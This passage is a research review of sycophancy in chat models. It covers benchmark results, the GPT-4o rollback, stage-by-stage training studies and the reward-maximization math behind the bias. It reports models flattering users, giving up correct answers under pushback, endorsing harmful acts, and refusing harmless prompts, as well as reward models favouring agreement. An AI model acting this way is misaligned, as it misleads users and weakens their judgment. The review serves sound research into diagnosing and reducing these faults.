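OpenAI said that it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and the scores partly support this. GPT-5 was more direct than GPT-4o and validated users less. But it accepted the user's framing more often in the two sets of prompts where accepting it is most questionable. It went along with 95% of the unsupported assumptions, the highest rate of any model tested.

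Another test uses pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. A model with a consistent view should find at most one writer blameless. In an average of 48% of pairs, the models told both writers that they were not in the wrong. GPT-4o did so in 40% and GPT-5 in 22%.

That test is probably the most trustworthy part of ELEPHANT, because the model gives only a verdict and its tone can't affect the score. Tone is a serious problem for the other measures. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write 50 pairs of replies with the same sympathetic opening. In each pair, one reply reached a justified conclusion and the other simply endorsed the user. ELEPHANT's validation check flagged all 50 justified replies and 48 of the endorsements. The framing check separated these pairs much better, but in a second experiment it flagged between 70% and 96% of correct replies, depending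 on their style. GPT-5's lower validation scores could therefore mean that it flatters less or only that it is less warm. The human baseline doesn't show which, since the top comments on r/AmITheAsshole are often very harsh.

ELEPHANT rated Gemini the least sycophantic of the models it tested, whereas SycEval had rated a Gemini model the most sycophantic. Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to coverage, since SycEval tests open agreement on verifiable matters and ELEPHANT mostly tests subjective positions and emotions. This is plausible, but SycEval's rankings are weak evidence because of how it treats corrections and how much its results depend on the grader.

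Attempts to reduce sycophancy are better evidence that its forms are separate. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Llama 70B that other researchers had adjusted internally to be more truthful. Its excess validation on general advice fell from 56 points to 18, but its acceptance of the user's framing fell only from 30 to 28, and it still sided with both parties in 62% of conflicts, down from 67%. Direct preference optimization on a smaller Llama model worked well against validation and indirectness but had almost no effect when used against acceptance of framing.

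### Users' liking for approval

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, which is 48 percentage points more and over twice as often. On posts whose writers the Reddit community had condemned, the models endorsed the writer in 51% of cases, while the rate for people was zero because the posts were selected that way. On statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, the models' rate was 47%. The paper's headline result is that models endorsed users "49% more often" than people. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, so this figure is in percentage points.

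These rates count only responses that clearly took a side. For the typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 responses to general requests. The 87% figure therefore doesn't mean that models approve of nearly everything users ask about.

The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those whose model endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

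Across the experiments, participants also rated endorsing responses 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the endorsing model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. Some called it objective or fair. These effects are moderate, and the experiments measured willingness to return after one session, not whether participants actually returned. They also compared endorsing responses with disapproving ones, because participants tended to read neutral responses as approval. The experiments therefore show that people prefer approval to criticism, but not whether they would prefer it to a tactful answer that takes no side.

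A friendlier style didn't change how right participants felt they were, which suggests that the endorsement causes the harm. But developers may find it hard to make a model warmer without making it more endorsing. Ye and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed how this preference can affect training. According to the company, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. Its general evaluations and a trial with some users looked good, so it released the update even though a few expert testers were uneasy. Within days, after public ridicule, it restored the previous version.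 It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to let behaviour problems block a release.

Ye and colleagues mention research in which people's impressions of sycophancy had three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People disliked some of these more than others, so complaints like those about GPT-4o can push developers to remove the gushing but leave the uncritical agreement.

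### Longer conversations with newer models

Most of these tests stop after one or two messages. FIGS, the benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, tests newer models in conversations where a simulated user sends five messages and adapts to each reply. In one example, a user who is anxious about a performance review presses the model to help justify manipulated test data. A judge model scores the conversation for sycophancy, not counting sympathy alone, and separately for whether the replies acknowledge what the user has shared.

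Without special instructions, the eight models' failure rates on the 390 sycophancy scenarios ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra had the second-lowest rate, 27%, and five of the eight models failed about half or more. The most common failure was giving up a well-supported position because the user insisted without offering new evidence. Models did best on science and technology and worst on family and friends, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that Claude was unusually sycophantic about relationships.

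Conversation length matters a great deal. About 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the model's first reply, so a one-message test would have missed nearly all of them. In Anthropic's data from real use, Ye and colleagues likewise found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of those without pushback.

The FIGS rates are not estimates of everyday behaviour. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. This makes the whole set harder and especially biases the comparison against DeepSeek, which failed 42% of the scenarios. A single judge model produced all the scores, though it agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

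A system prompt that told models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models tested. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27% to 3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64% to 7%. But the models also became colder. On the 110 scenarios that test acknowledgment, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5% to 42%, as its replies ignored or distorted what the user had confided. A third prompt asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. It cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested with it, without making them colder, although the researchers had tuned the prompt to their own scoring rules.

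### A verdict for each form

If sycophancy shared a cause with the other faults, it should have declined along with them. One form, giving up a correct multiple-choice answer because a supposed expert contradicts it, has declined further than padding or needless refusals. The best models of 2025 almost never did this, even without an instruction in the system prompt. By the lenient standard, a developer can count this form as fixed in those models. It isn't fixed across the industry, and how rarely a model gives in to the expert may partly reflect stubbornness.

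Excessive validation and vagueness fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but it's unclear how far they should fall. A model would score zero on ELEPHANT if it were as validating and vague as strangers on the internet, and it could score below zero by being unkind. Until researchers can tell deserved sympathy from flattery, which FIGS attempts to do, a lower score is only weak evidence that the fault has been fixed.

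Accepting a user's doubtful framing remains an unsolved problem. GPT-5 did worse on it than GPT-4o in two of three sets of prompts, and the training method that reduced the other features of sycophancy had little effect on this one.

Models' tendency to yield to persistent pressure is at best suppressed. A few sentences in a system prompt can prevent most of these failures, which is encouraging for companies that build products on these models. But the failures return without the prompt, so the models fail the fourth of the seven tests. People who use a model with its default settings see more of these failures, most likely in conversations about family and friends, where a bad answer can end a relationship.

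There is no comparable series of results across model generations for unearned praise and withheld criticism. Nobody yet knows whether a novelist who submits the same chapter to this year's model is more likely to be told about the problem with the sister's name.

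## Faults inherited from pretraining and faults added by preference tuning

The forecast's first premise is that post-training gave chat models their faults, but some of those faults may come from pretraining. Researchers can check by measuring a behaviour in the base model, again after supervised fine-tuning, and again after preference tuning. A fault is inherited to the extent that the base model already has it, and added to the extent that a later stage increases it. Outsiders can run this test only on the few models whose developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, from each stage.

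### Why base models are hard to test

Because a base model has no assistant role, its reply to a user's opinion depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles. It will probably agree if the prompt reads like a forum for like-minded hobbyists, but not if it reads like a debate. Researchers can give base models a plain question-and-answer layout and chat models their usual format, but then the models differ in prompt as well as training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, ran every model in both formats. They still had to exclude one base model from their conversation test because it stopped answering with one of the listed options.

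Base models also change their answers for no good reason. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote the model's first answer, so that every checkpoint started from the same one, and then added a remark from the user. After its first stage of pretraining, the open model OLMo 3 abandoned that answer 46% of the time even when the user said only that they had been looking at the question again that evening. A test without this neutral remark would count such instability as sycophancy.

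Recent pretraining text also contains chatbot output. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Qwen2.5 followed misleading hints more often than its chat version, unlike the other four base models they tested. Earlier Qwen chat models had helped filter Qwen2.5's pretraining data and written some of it. Gupta and colleagues could not test whether this was the cause, but a behavior that a base model learns from such text may come from another model's post-training.

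### Results from 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user with stated views, then asked for the model's own opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. Yao and colleagues report that, in these tests, large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. It grew with model size among models of up to 52 billion weights. In 2023, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist put the language-research questions to OpenAI's base models and found little or no tendency to agree. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user.

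In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues asked Google's PaLM models the same kinds of questions. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from the model with 8 billion weights to the one with 62 billion, and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Instruction tuning, here a form of supervised fine-tuning, raised agreement by 26.0% in the smallest model. Human approval can't easily explain that increase, because this training used no preference comparisons. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training examples may not have taught the models to distinguish a user's opinions from their instructions.

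To reduce sycophancy, the researchers trained the models on claims whose truth didn't depend on the user's opinion. For example, an invented professor might deny that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and the correct response was to disagree with the professor. The researchers left out claims that the model couldn't judge correctly by itself, since those would have taught it to agree or disagree at random. Training took between 20 minutes and six hours, depending on the model, and reduced agreement on the opinion questions by 4.7% to 10.0%. For the smallest model, the reduction was about a third of the increase from instruction tuning.

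The larger models also stopped agreeing with absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user endorsed them, but the smallest model began to agree with all of them. Although the remedy took little compute, it worked better on plain falsehoods than on opinions, and only if the model could already tell true statements from false ones.

### Stage-by-stage comparisons since then

*Don't Blame The Preferences* applied the full test to several open models, using three existing benchmarks. The rebuttal test counts correct answers that a model abandons when the user argues back, the opinion test uses the questions from Perez and colleagues, and the advice test averages four of ELEPHANT's measures. The table gives sycophancy rates in percent. The final OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models also went through reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

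| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
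| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons. Every model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference tuning. That percentage somewhat overstates the paper's case on the opinion test, because a model that ignored the user would still agree half the time. If only agreement above 50% is counted, Tülu 3's excess after supervised fine-tuning was 83% of its excess after preference tuning. Of the final model's 43.5-point excess, 22.1 points came from the base model, 12.7 from supervised fine-tuning and 7.2 from preference tuning.

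The main finding holds after this correction, but the rebuttal rows are harder to interpret. Base models yielded most in those rows, which may largely reflect the instability that Huang and Cai controlled for.

Yao and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by separating how much a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. For a multiple-choice question, they define

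$$\text{lead}=\log p(\text{own answer})-\log p(\text{suggested answer}),\qquad \text{push}=\text{lead}_{\text{before}}-\text{lead}_{\text{after}}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to an option, and "before" and "after" refer to adding the claim to the prompt. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If the lead is 2 and the push is 3, it switches. If post-training raises the lead to 6 and the push to 4, the model keeps its answer, although the claim now influences it more.

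In tests of 13 checkpoints, every base model already shifted its answers towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted them further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. But just writing "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement, so much of this shift was not deference.

In conversations, by contrast, base models mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Released chat models gave up more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

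Other comparisons support the distinction between influence and firmness, though not every detail. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) found that post-training cut the rate of switching to a suggested wrong answer from 23.3% to 16.3%, mainly by making models more confident in the correct answer, although some small models got worse. Gupta and colleagues found the reverse. Switching in OLMo 2 rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. They included other kinds of misleading hint, such as worked examples with wrong answers, but four of their five base models hardly ever switched in response to any hint. Since the studies tested many of the same models, differences in the prompts are the most likely explanation for the conflicting results.

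The broadest survey, by Huang and Cai, covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. It found that most models already yielded to users' opinions before post-training, but that the behaviour began at different points. In OLMo 3, an opposing opinion from the user raised the chance that the model would abandon its answer by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points soon after developers began mixing instructions and answers into the later pretraining data. Apertus, a Swiss open model, changed little until supervised fine-tuning, although its pretraining text also included some instruction-style material.

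Post-training moved the average up or down, typically by about 11 points. It also largely determined which questions a model yielded on, so two chat models built from the same base yielded on different ones. A model could therefore inherit a tendency to yield from its base, but its developer would still have to look for the worst cases after post-training.

Sycophancy is thus partly inherited and partly added, and much of the added part appears before preference tuning. Human preferences may still be indirectly responsible. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that other companies' preference-tuned chat models wrote many of the answers in the fine-tuning data.

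### The origins of the other faults

Hallucination is largely inherited from pretraining, since fitting a model to text produces errors even when the text is true. Post-training can make the errors more confident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a Mistral model and found that direct preference optimization left it significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that the problem starts earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, confident errors rose from 0.28% in the base model to 1.16% after that stage, with answers of similar length.

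The conversational format may contribute to miscalibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

Post-training adds most refusals and boilerplate. A base model trained on ordinary text is unlikely to reply that it cannot help, and "As an AI language model" would have been a strange phrase before chatbots existed. Developers teach refusals through examples, and the results depend heavily on the details of training. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), a Llama model refused about 30% of harmless prompts after one preference-tuning run and about 75% after another. A base model trained on recent web text might also produce some refusals, because that text contains chatbots' replies.

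Excess length and stylistic tics come from both pretraining and preference tuning. Web pages contain plenty of long explanations, lists and em dashes, so a base model can produce all of them. Reward models then give length and formatting more weight than people do, and one common training algorithm lengthens wrong answers even without a reward for length. The habit of mentioning goblins came mainly from a reward, but the overuse of "delve" could have begun in pretraining text, in fine-tuning examples or in raters' choices. The origins of these faults are less certain than those of sycophancy because the main experiments on length and formatting began with models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

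### What origin predicts about repair

People often infer that added faults are easy to remove and inherited ones are hard to remove, and some evidence supports this. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that a round of supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration in a small Qwen model after reinforcement learning had damaged it. Among the forms of sycophancy in the advice test, acceptance of the user's framing was already common in base models, and it is also the form that direct preference optimization barely reduced in the ELEPHANT experiments.

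A fault added by preference tuning can be very hard to find in the data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that when users objected to correct answers, OLMo 3 abandoned them 12% of the time before preference tuning and 32% after. In about half of the comparisons used for tuning, the preferred response came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. The large model yielded to users 22.5 times as often as the small one.

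The preferred responses did not look more sycophantic than the rejected ones. About 6% of each agreed with a stance the user had taken, and when only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was usually the rejected one. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 comparisons, choosing those that seemed to contribute most to sycophancy, but it barely fell because the signal was spread too thinly across the data. The same method had previously reduced a different fault by 63% with 30,000 comparisons removed.

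Changing the source of the responses worked much better. Training only on the comparisons between the two Qwen models gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels gave 0.6%. The swap is impractical because it trains a model to prefer the small model's worse answers, but it does identify the cause. A more practical remedy is to choose both responses from a varied pool of models. Tülu 3's developers did this, and its sycophancy fell slightly during preference tuning.

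Inherited faults can also be easy to correct. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, stops a base model from answering one question with more questions. Kalai and colleagues note that several post-training methods have reduced how often models repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which they learn from human writing. In these cases developers can readily say what the right answer looks like.

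Knowing whether a fault was inherited or added helps developers choose a repair more than it helps them predict how hard the repair will be. As in the goblin calculation, full optimization multiplies the odds of a faulty response against an otherwise similar good one, by $e^{-g/\beta}$, where $g$ is how much more reward the good response earns. If a reward added the fault, developers can remove that reward and retrain from a checkpoint that never had the habit. The fault then stays rare even if the new reward is neutral ($g=0$), because a neutral reward leaves the odds unchanged. For the same reason, an inherited fault stays common unless the reward favors the good response. Reducing a model's chance of yielding from 50% to 1% takes a reward gap of $\beta\ln 99$, or about $4.6\beta$, and developers may have to repeat the training for every new base model.

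To reduce sycophancy, developers need to choose fine-tuning examples and preference pairs that don't teach a model to give way when a user merely objects. They also need to train against the model's readiness to use claims in the prompt, which it inherits from pretraining. That readiness is partly desirable, since a model should give a professor's claims more weight than those of a stranger who is usually wrong, so the training has to teach the model which claims deserve weight, not to ignore them all.

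## Flawed feedback and the effect of reward maximization

Preference tuning made some open models more sycophantic and others less so. The direction depends on the reward, which can depart from what is good for the user in two places. Let $q$ be the true quality of a response, $u$ the score that would exactly reproduce the evaluators' choices, and $r$ the reward model's score. Then

$$r = q + (u-q) + (r-u)$$

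The first bracketed term is the evaluators' error. If raters enjoy seeing a novelist praised, this term is positive for flattering reviews. The second is the reward model's error. For example, the model may learn to reward warmth because accurate answers also tended to be warm.

Reward maximization makes responses more common when evaluator error and reward-model error together greatly inflate their reward, though it adds no error to any single response. Better evaluators reduce evaluator error, and more comparisons or a larger reward model reduce reward-model error. A larger penalty weight $\beta$ limits how far maximization can go.

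### How a small bias grows

The optimum of the penalized objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Let $g$ be any feature of a response, for example 1 if it agrees with a mistaken user and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ after training is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[g\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

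When $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of rewards, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$. Substituting this and dropping the terms in $1/\beta^2$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]+\frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g,r)$$

A feature becomes more common when responses with it tend to score above average, because its covariance with reward is then positive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves this result and applies it to agreement with false beliefs. For a yes-or-no feature, the covariance equals $p(1-p)\Delta$, where $p$ is the share of responses with the feature and $\Delta$ is their average advantage in reward.

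Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time, and agreement earns 0.5 extra reward. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7, and full optimization multiplies them by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.5$ the factor is about 2.7 and agreement rises to 54%. At $\beta=0.25$ the factor is about 7.4 and agreement rises to 76%. The first-order formula gives similar values, 51% and 72%.

The raters in this example need only a moderate preference for agreement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means they pick the agreeing response 62% of the time.

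A model is much safer if it rarely agrees with mistaken users to begin with. If it agrees 1% of the time at first, the same reward raises that to only 2.7% or 6.9%. This may be one reason well-informed models seldom yield on factual questions.

Stronger maximization doesn't always increase sycophancy, because rare responses with very high scores matter more as $\beta$ falls. In a variant of an example from the paper, agreement always scores 1, 90% of corrections score 0, and the other 10% are excellent and score 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so weak optimization at $\beta=2$ raises agreement from 30% to 34%. At $\beta=0.5$, the excellent corrections dominate and agreement falls to 7%. A few flattering responses with very high scores could instead make sycophancy more common.

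### What raters and reward models favour

Sharma and colleagues examined whether raters preferred responses that agreed with the user in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression used these features to predict which response the rater had chosen. Its predictions were correct for 71.3% of new comparisons, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

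No feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, although an authoritative tone sometimes had a stronger one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. If agreement had the full 6-point effect, the reward gap would be about 0.24. That gap would raise agreement in the example above from 30% to 41% at $\beta=0.5$ and to 53% at $\beta=0.25$.

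These data come from ordinary conversations, where agreeing with the user is often correct. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 266 common misconceptions, comparing a persuasive response that endorsed each misconception with one that corrected it.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections were single sentences such as "I don't think that's right", so a preference for explanations may account for much of this result. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

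Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, as users would, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up. The sycophantic responses were also unusually persuasive because each was the best of 4,096 attempts by a model told to deceive, so ordinary ones would probably fool fewer people.

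Sharma and colleagues then used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of 4,096 responses from that deceptive model. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected response was sycophantic about 75% of the time. For about 25% of these misconceptions, none of the responses clearly refuted the false claim, so even a perfect judge would have selected a sycophantic one. Flaws in the reward therefore account for about 50 of the 75 percentage points, and the lack of a truthful response accounts for the rest.

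The reward model did better when the researchers began the conversation it was scoring with a request for truthful answers. Evidently, it could tell truth from flattery better than its ordinary scores reflected. This suggests that developers could get a better reward from the same model, at least on facts it has learned.

Maximizing reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its feedback to the user's taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. But picking the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model made the output less likely to repeat the user's mistakes or adopt an answer the user suggested.

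*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* offers the explanation that the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others. The researchers took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. They had a model write 64 responses to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

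Those scores also predicted the effect of maximization. When the researchers generated more responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and fell on the others. The averages in most sycophancy tests could therefore hide large changes in both directions.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they may have differed in warmth or confidence as well as content. The reward models were also small, and one used DeBERTa, an older kind of language model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, but much less in the four newer ones than in the one based on DeBERTa.

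### Sycophancy compared with length, layout, jargon and vagueness

Researchers who study reward models often treat sycophancy and length as two cases of the same problem. For example, *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark that lists both as "superficial quality" biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this grouping most directly by measuring sycophancy, length, list-like structure, jargon and vagueness in the same way.

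For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite and the original answer, cancels out changes caused by rewriting alone. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the human preference.

The researchers then tested four reward models trained on the same public set of comparisons. "Skew" is how often a reward model scored the version with the feature higher, and "miscalibration" is how often its choice differed from the human majority.

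To fix this, the researchers fine-tuned the reward models on new pairs in which only the rejected response had the feature. They made these pairs by taking comparisons where neither response had the feature and rewriting the rejected one to include it. The last two columns of the table give the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Change in skew after repair | Change in miscalibration after repair |
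|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 34% | −15 (−30 to −1) | −3 (−18 to +11) |
| Structure | 90% | About the same | −10 (−20 to 0) | +5 (−5 to +15) |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% | −26 (−39 to −13) | −17 (−31 to −3) |
| Vagueness | 61% | Much lower | −30 (−43 to −17) | −23 (−36 to −9) |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people | About 50% | −8 (−23 to +7) | +4 (−11 to +19) |

People disliked added length and jargon, but the reward models failed to learn this. A reward model that copied people's preferences exactly would push a language model away from both, so the main problem was the reward model's error, and correcting it helped. People were evenly split on sycophancy, and the reward models favored it at about the same overall rate, so copying people's preferences exactly would leave sycophancy roughly where it was.

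The reward models still disagreed with people about individual sycophantic responses. Their miscalibration, the share of pairs on which they disagreed with people, was 40.6%, compared with the 50% expected if both chose between the two versions at random. The repair taught the models to penalize sycophancy in general but didn't help them identify the cases that people disliked. Miscalibration rose to 44.4% after the repair, although a change of this size could easily be chance.

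Language models acting as judges favored sycophancy more than the human raters did. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with such judges would add pressure towards sycophancy that the humans had not applied.

These results cover a mild form of sycophancy. The questions expressed opinions, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the rewriting instructions asked for more agreement without overdoing it. People may reasonably not mind a friendly opening, but their indifference here doesn't mean they would accept a false medical claim. The sycophancy repair also used only 500 new examples, compared with 1,000 for length and vagueness, so it might have worked better with more.

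*One Bias After Another* gives another reason to separate sycophancy from the simpler biases. It places sycophancy among the biases that are hard to fix with simple linear corrections, because the bias and the useful reward signal point in the same direction in the reward model's activations. Subtracting the bias would therefore also remove part of the useful signal.

### When more maximization makes responses worse

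Even ideal evaluators can't prevent the reward model from making mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, isolated this problem by replacing people with a large reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons without noise. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, maximized the smaller models' scores, and measured how the true score changed.

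The true score first rose and then fell, even as the score being maximized kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. The gain in true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where best-of-$n$ means generating $n$ responses and keeping the highest-scoring one, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Under best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is gone at $d=a/b$, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

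Random error in the reward can't explain the fall in quality. If the reward is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the quality, half of any gain in the reward is real, so quality keeps rising. The fall must come from another kind of error, such as one that grows as responses become less like those the reward model was trained on.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The penalty on divergence mainly acted like stopping training early, since it did not improve the true score at any given distance.

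Overoptimization also occurs in direct preference optimization, even though the method uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted the win rates of models trained this way. Correcting for length did not reduce the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a judge of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

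$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. The best $K$ therefore grows only with the logarithm of $M$. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises $\ln M$ by half, and the achievable gain by about 22%.

The labels in these experiments were correct by construction. If raters favour agreement, however, more comparisons teach the reward model that preference more accurately. A developer who collects more of the same data to fix sycophancy could end up with a reward model that matches the raters better but doesn't reward candour any more than before.

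### What perfect feedback would leave

If evaluators knew the relevant facts and judged each response by its value to the user, and a reward model reproduced their judgments exactly, most of the pressure towards each fault would disappear. Some pressure would remain in each case, but it would differ from fault to fault.

| Fault | What would remain | What an evaluator needs in order to spot it |
|---|---|---|
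| Excess length | Any length effect in the training algorithm | The question and the response |
| Over-refusal | Mistakes about users whose purpose the model can't know | An estimate of the harm an answer could do |
| Stylistic tics | Habits that look harmless in a single response | Many responses side by side |
| Hallucination | Errors that the model can't tell from knowledge | The facts |
| Sycophancy | Errors about when the user is right | The facts and the user's stated views |

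Tics are the odd case, because perfect judgments of single responses wouldn't prevent a thousand goblins. Developers have to count across responses.

Some sycophancy would remain even with better feedback, because an uncertain model that gives users' claims sensible weight will sometimes yield to a user who turns out to be wrong. It should yield mostly when it was unsure of its own answer. But Yao and colleagues found that when a user objected and named an alternative, most current post-trained open models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Better feedback could therefore still remove a great deal of sycophancy.

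The last column matters more for the forecast. Ordinary raters can already spot padding, and in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues they penalized it. Raters often lack the knowledge to spot sycophancy or hallucination. But they may still like a response that supports a user's claim when they can't check the claim, while they have no particular reason to favour a hallucinated error such as a wrong birthday.

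### A flaw in the data or a limit on what evaluators can check

Some of the evidence suggests that sycophancy is only a flaw in the data. The raters favored agreement only slightly, and they also rewarded truth. Independent crowd-workers mostly preferred a good correction even when they couldn't look anything up, and newer reward models are less sycophantic than older ones.

Researchers can also create the fault through data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added sycophantic phrases to part of a preference dataset. A standard reward model trained on this data was vulnerable to flattering but wrong responses and generally had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

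If the bias comes from the data, better data should be able to remove it. Developers could pay experts, let raters check facts, and stop asking people to judge answers to their own questions, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures makes sycophancy worse because a rater who wrote the prompt is more likely to share its mistake. Nobody has tested the conjecture, but OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in its GPT-4o update fits it.

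The same paper derives the smallest correction that stops reward maximization from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever a response agrees with a mistaken user. In the worked example, subtracting 0.5 cancels the bonus for agreement and keeps the rate of agreement at its original 30%. A larger penalty would lower that rate.

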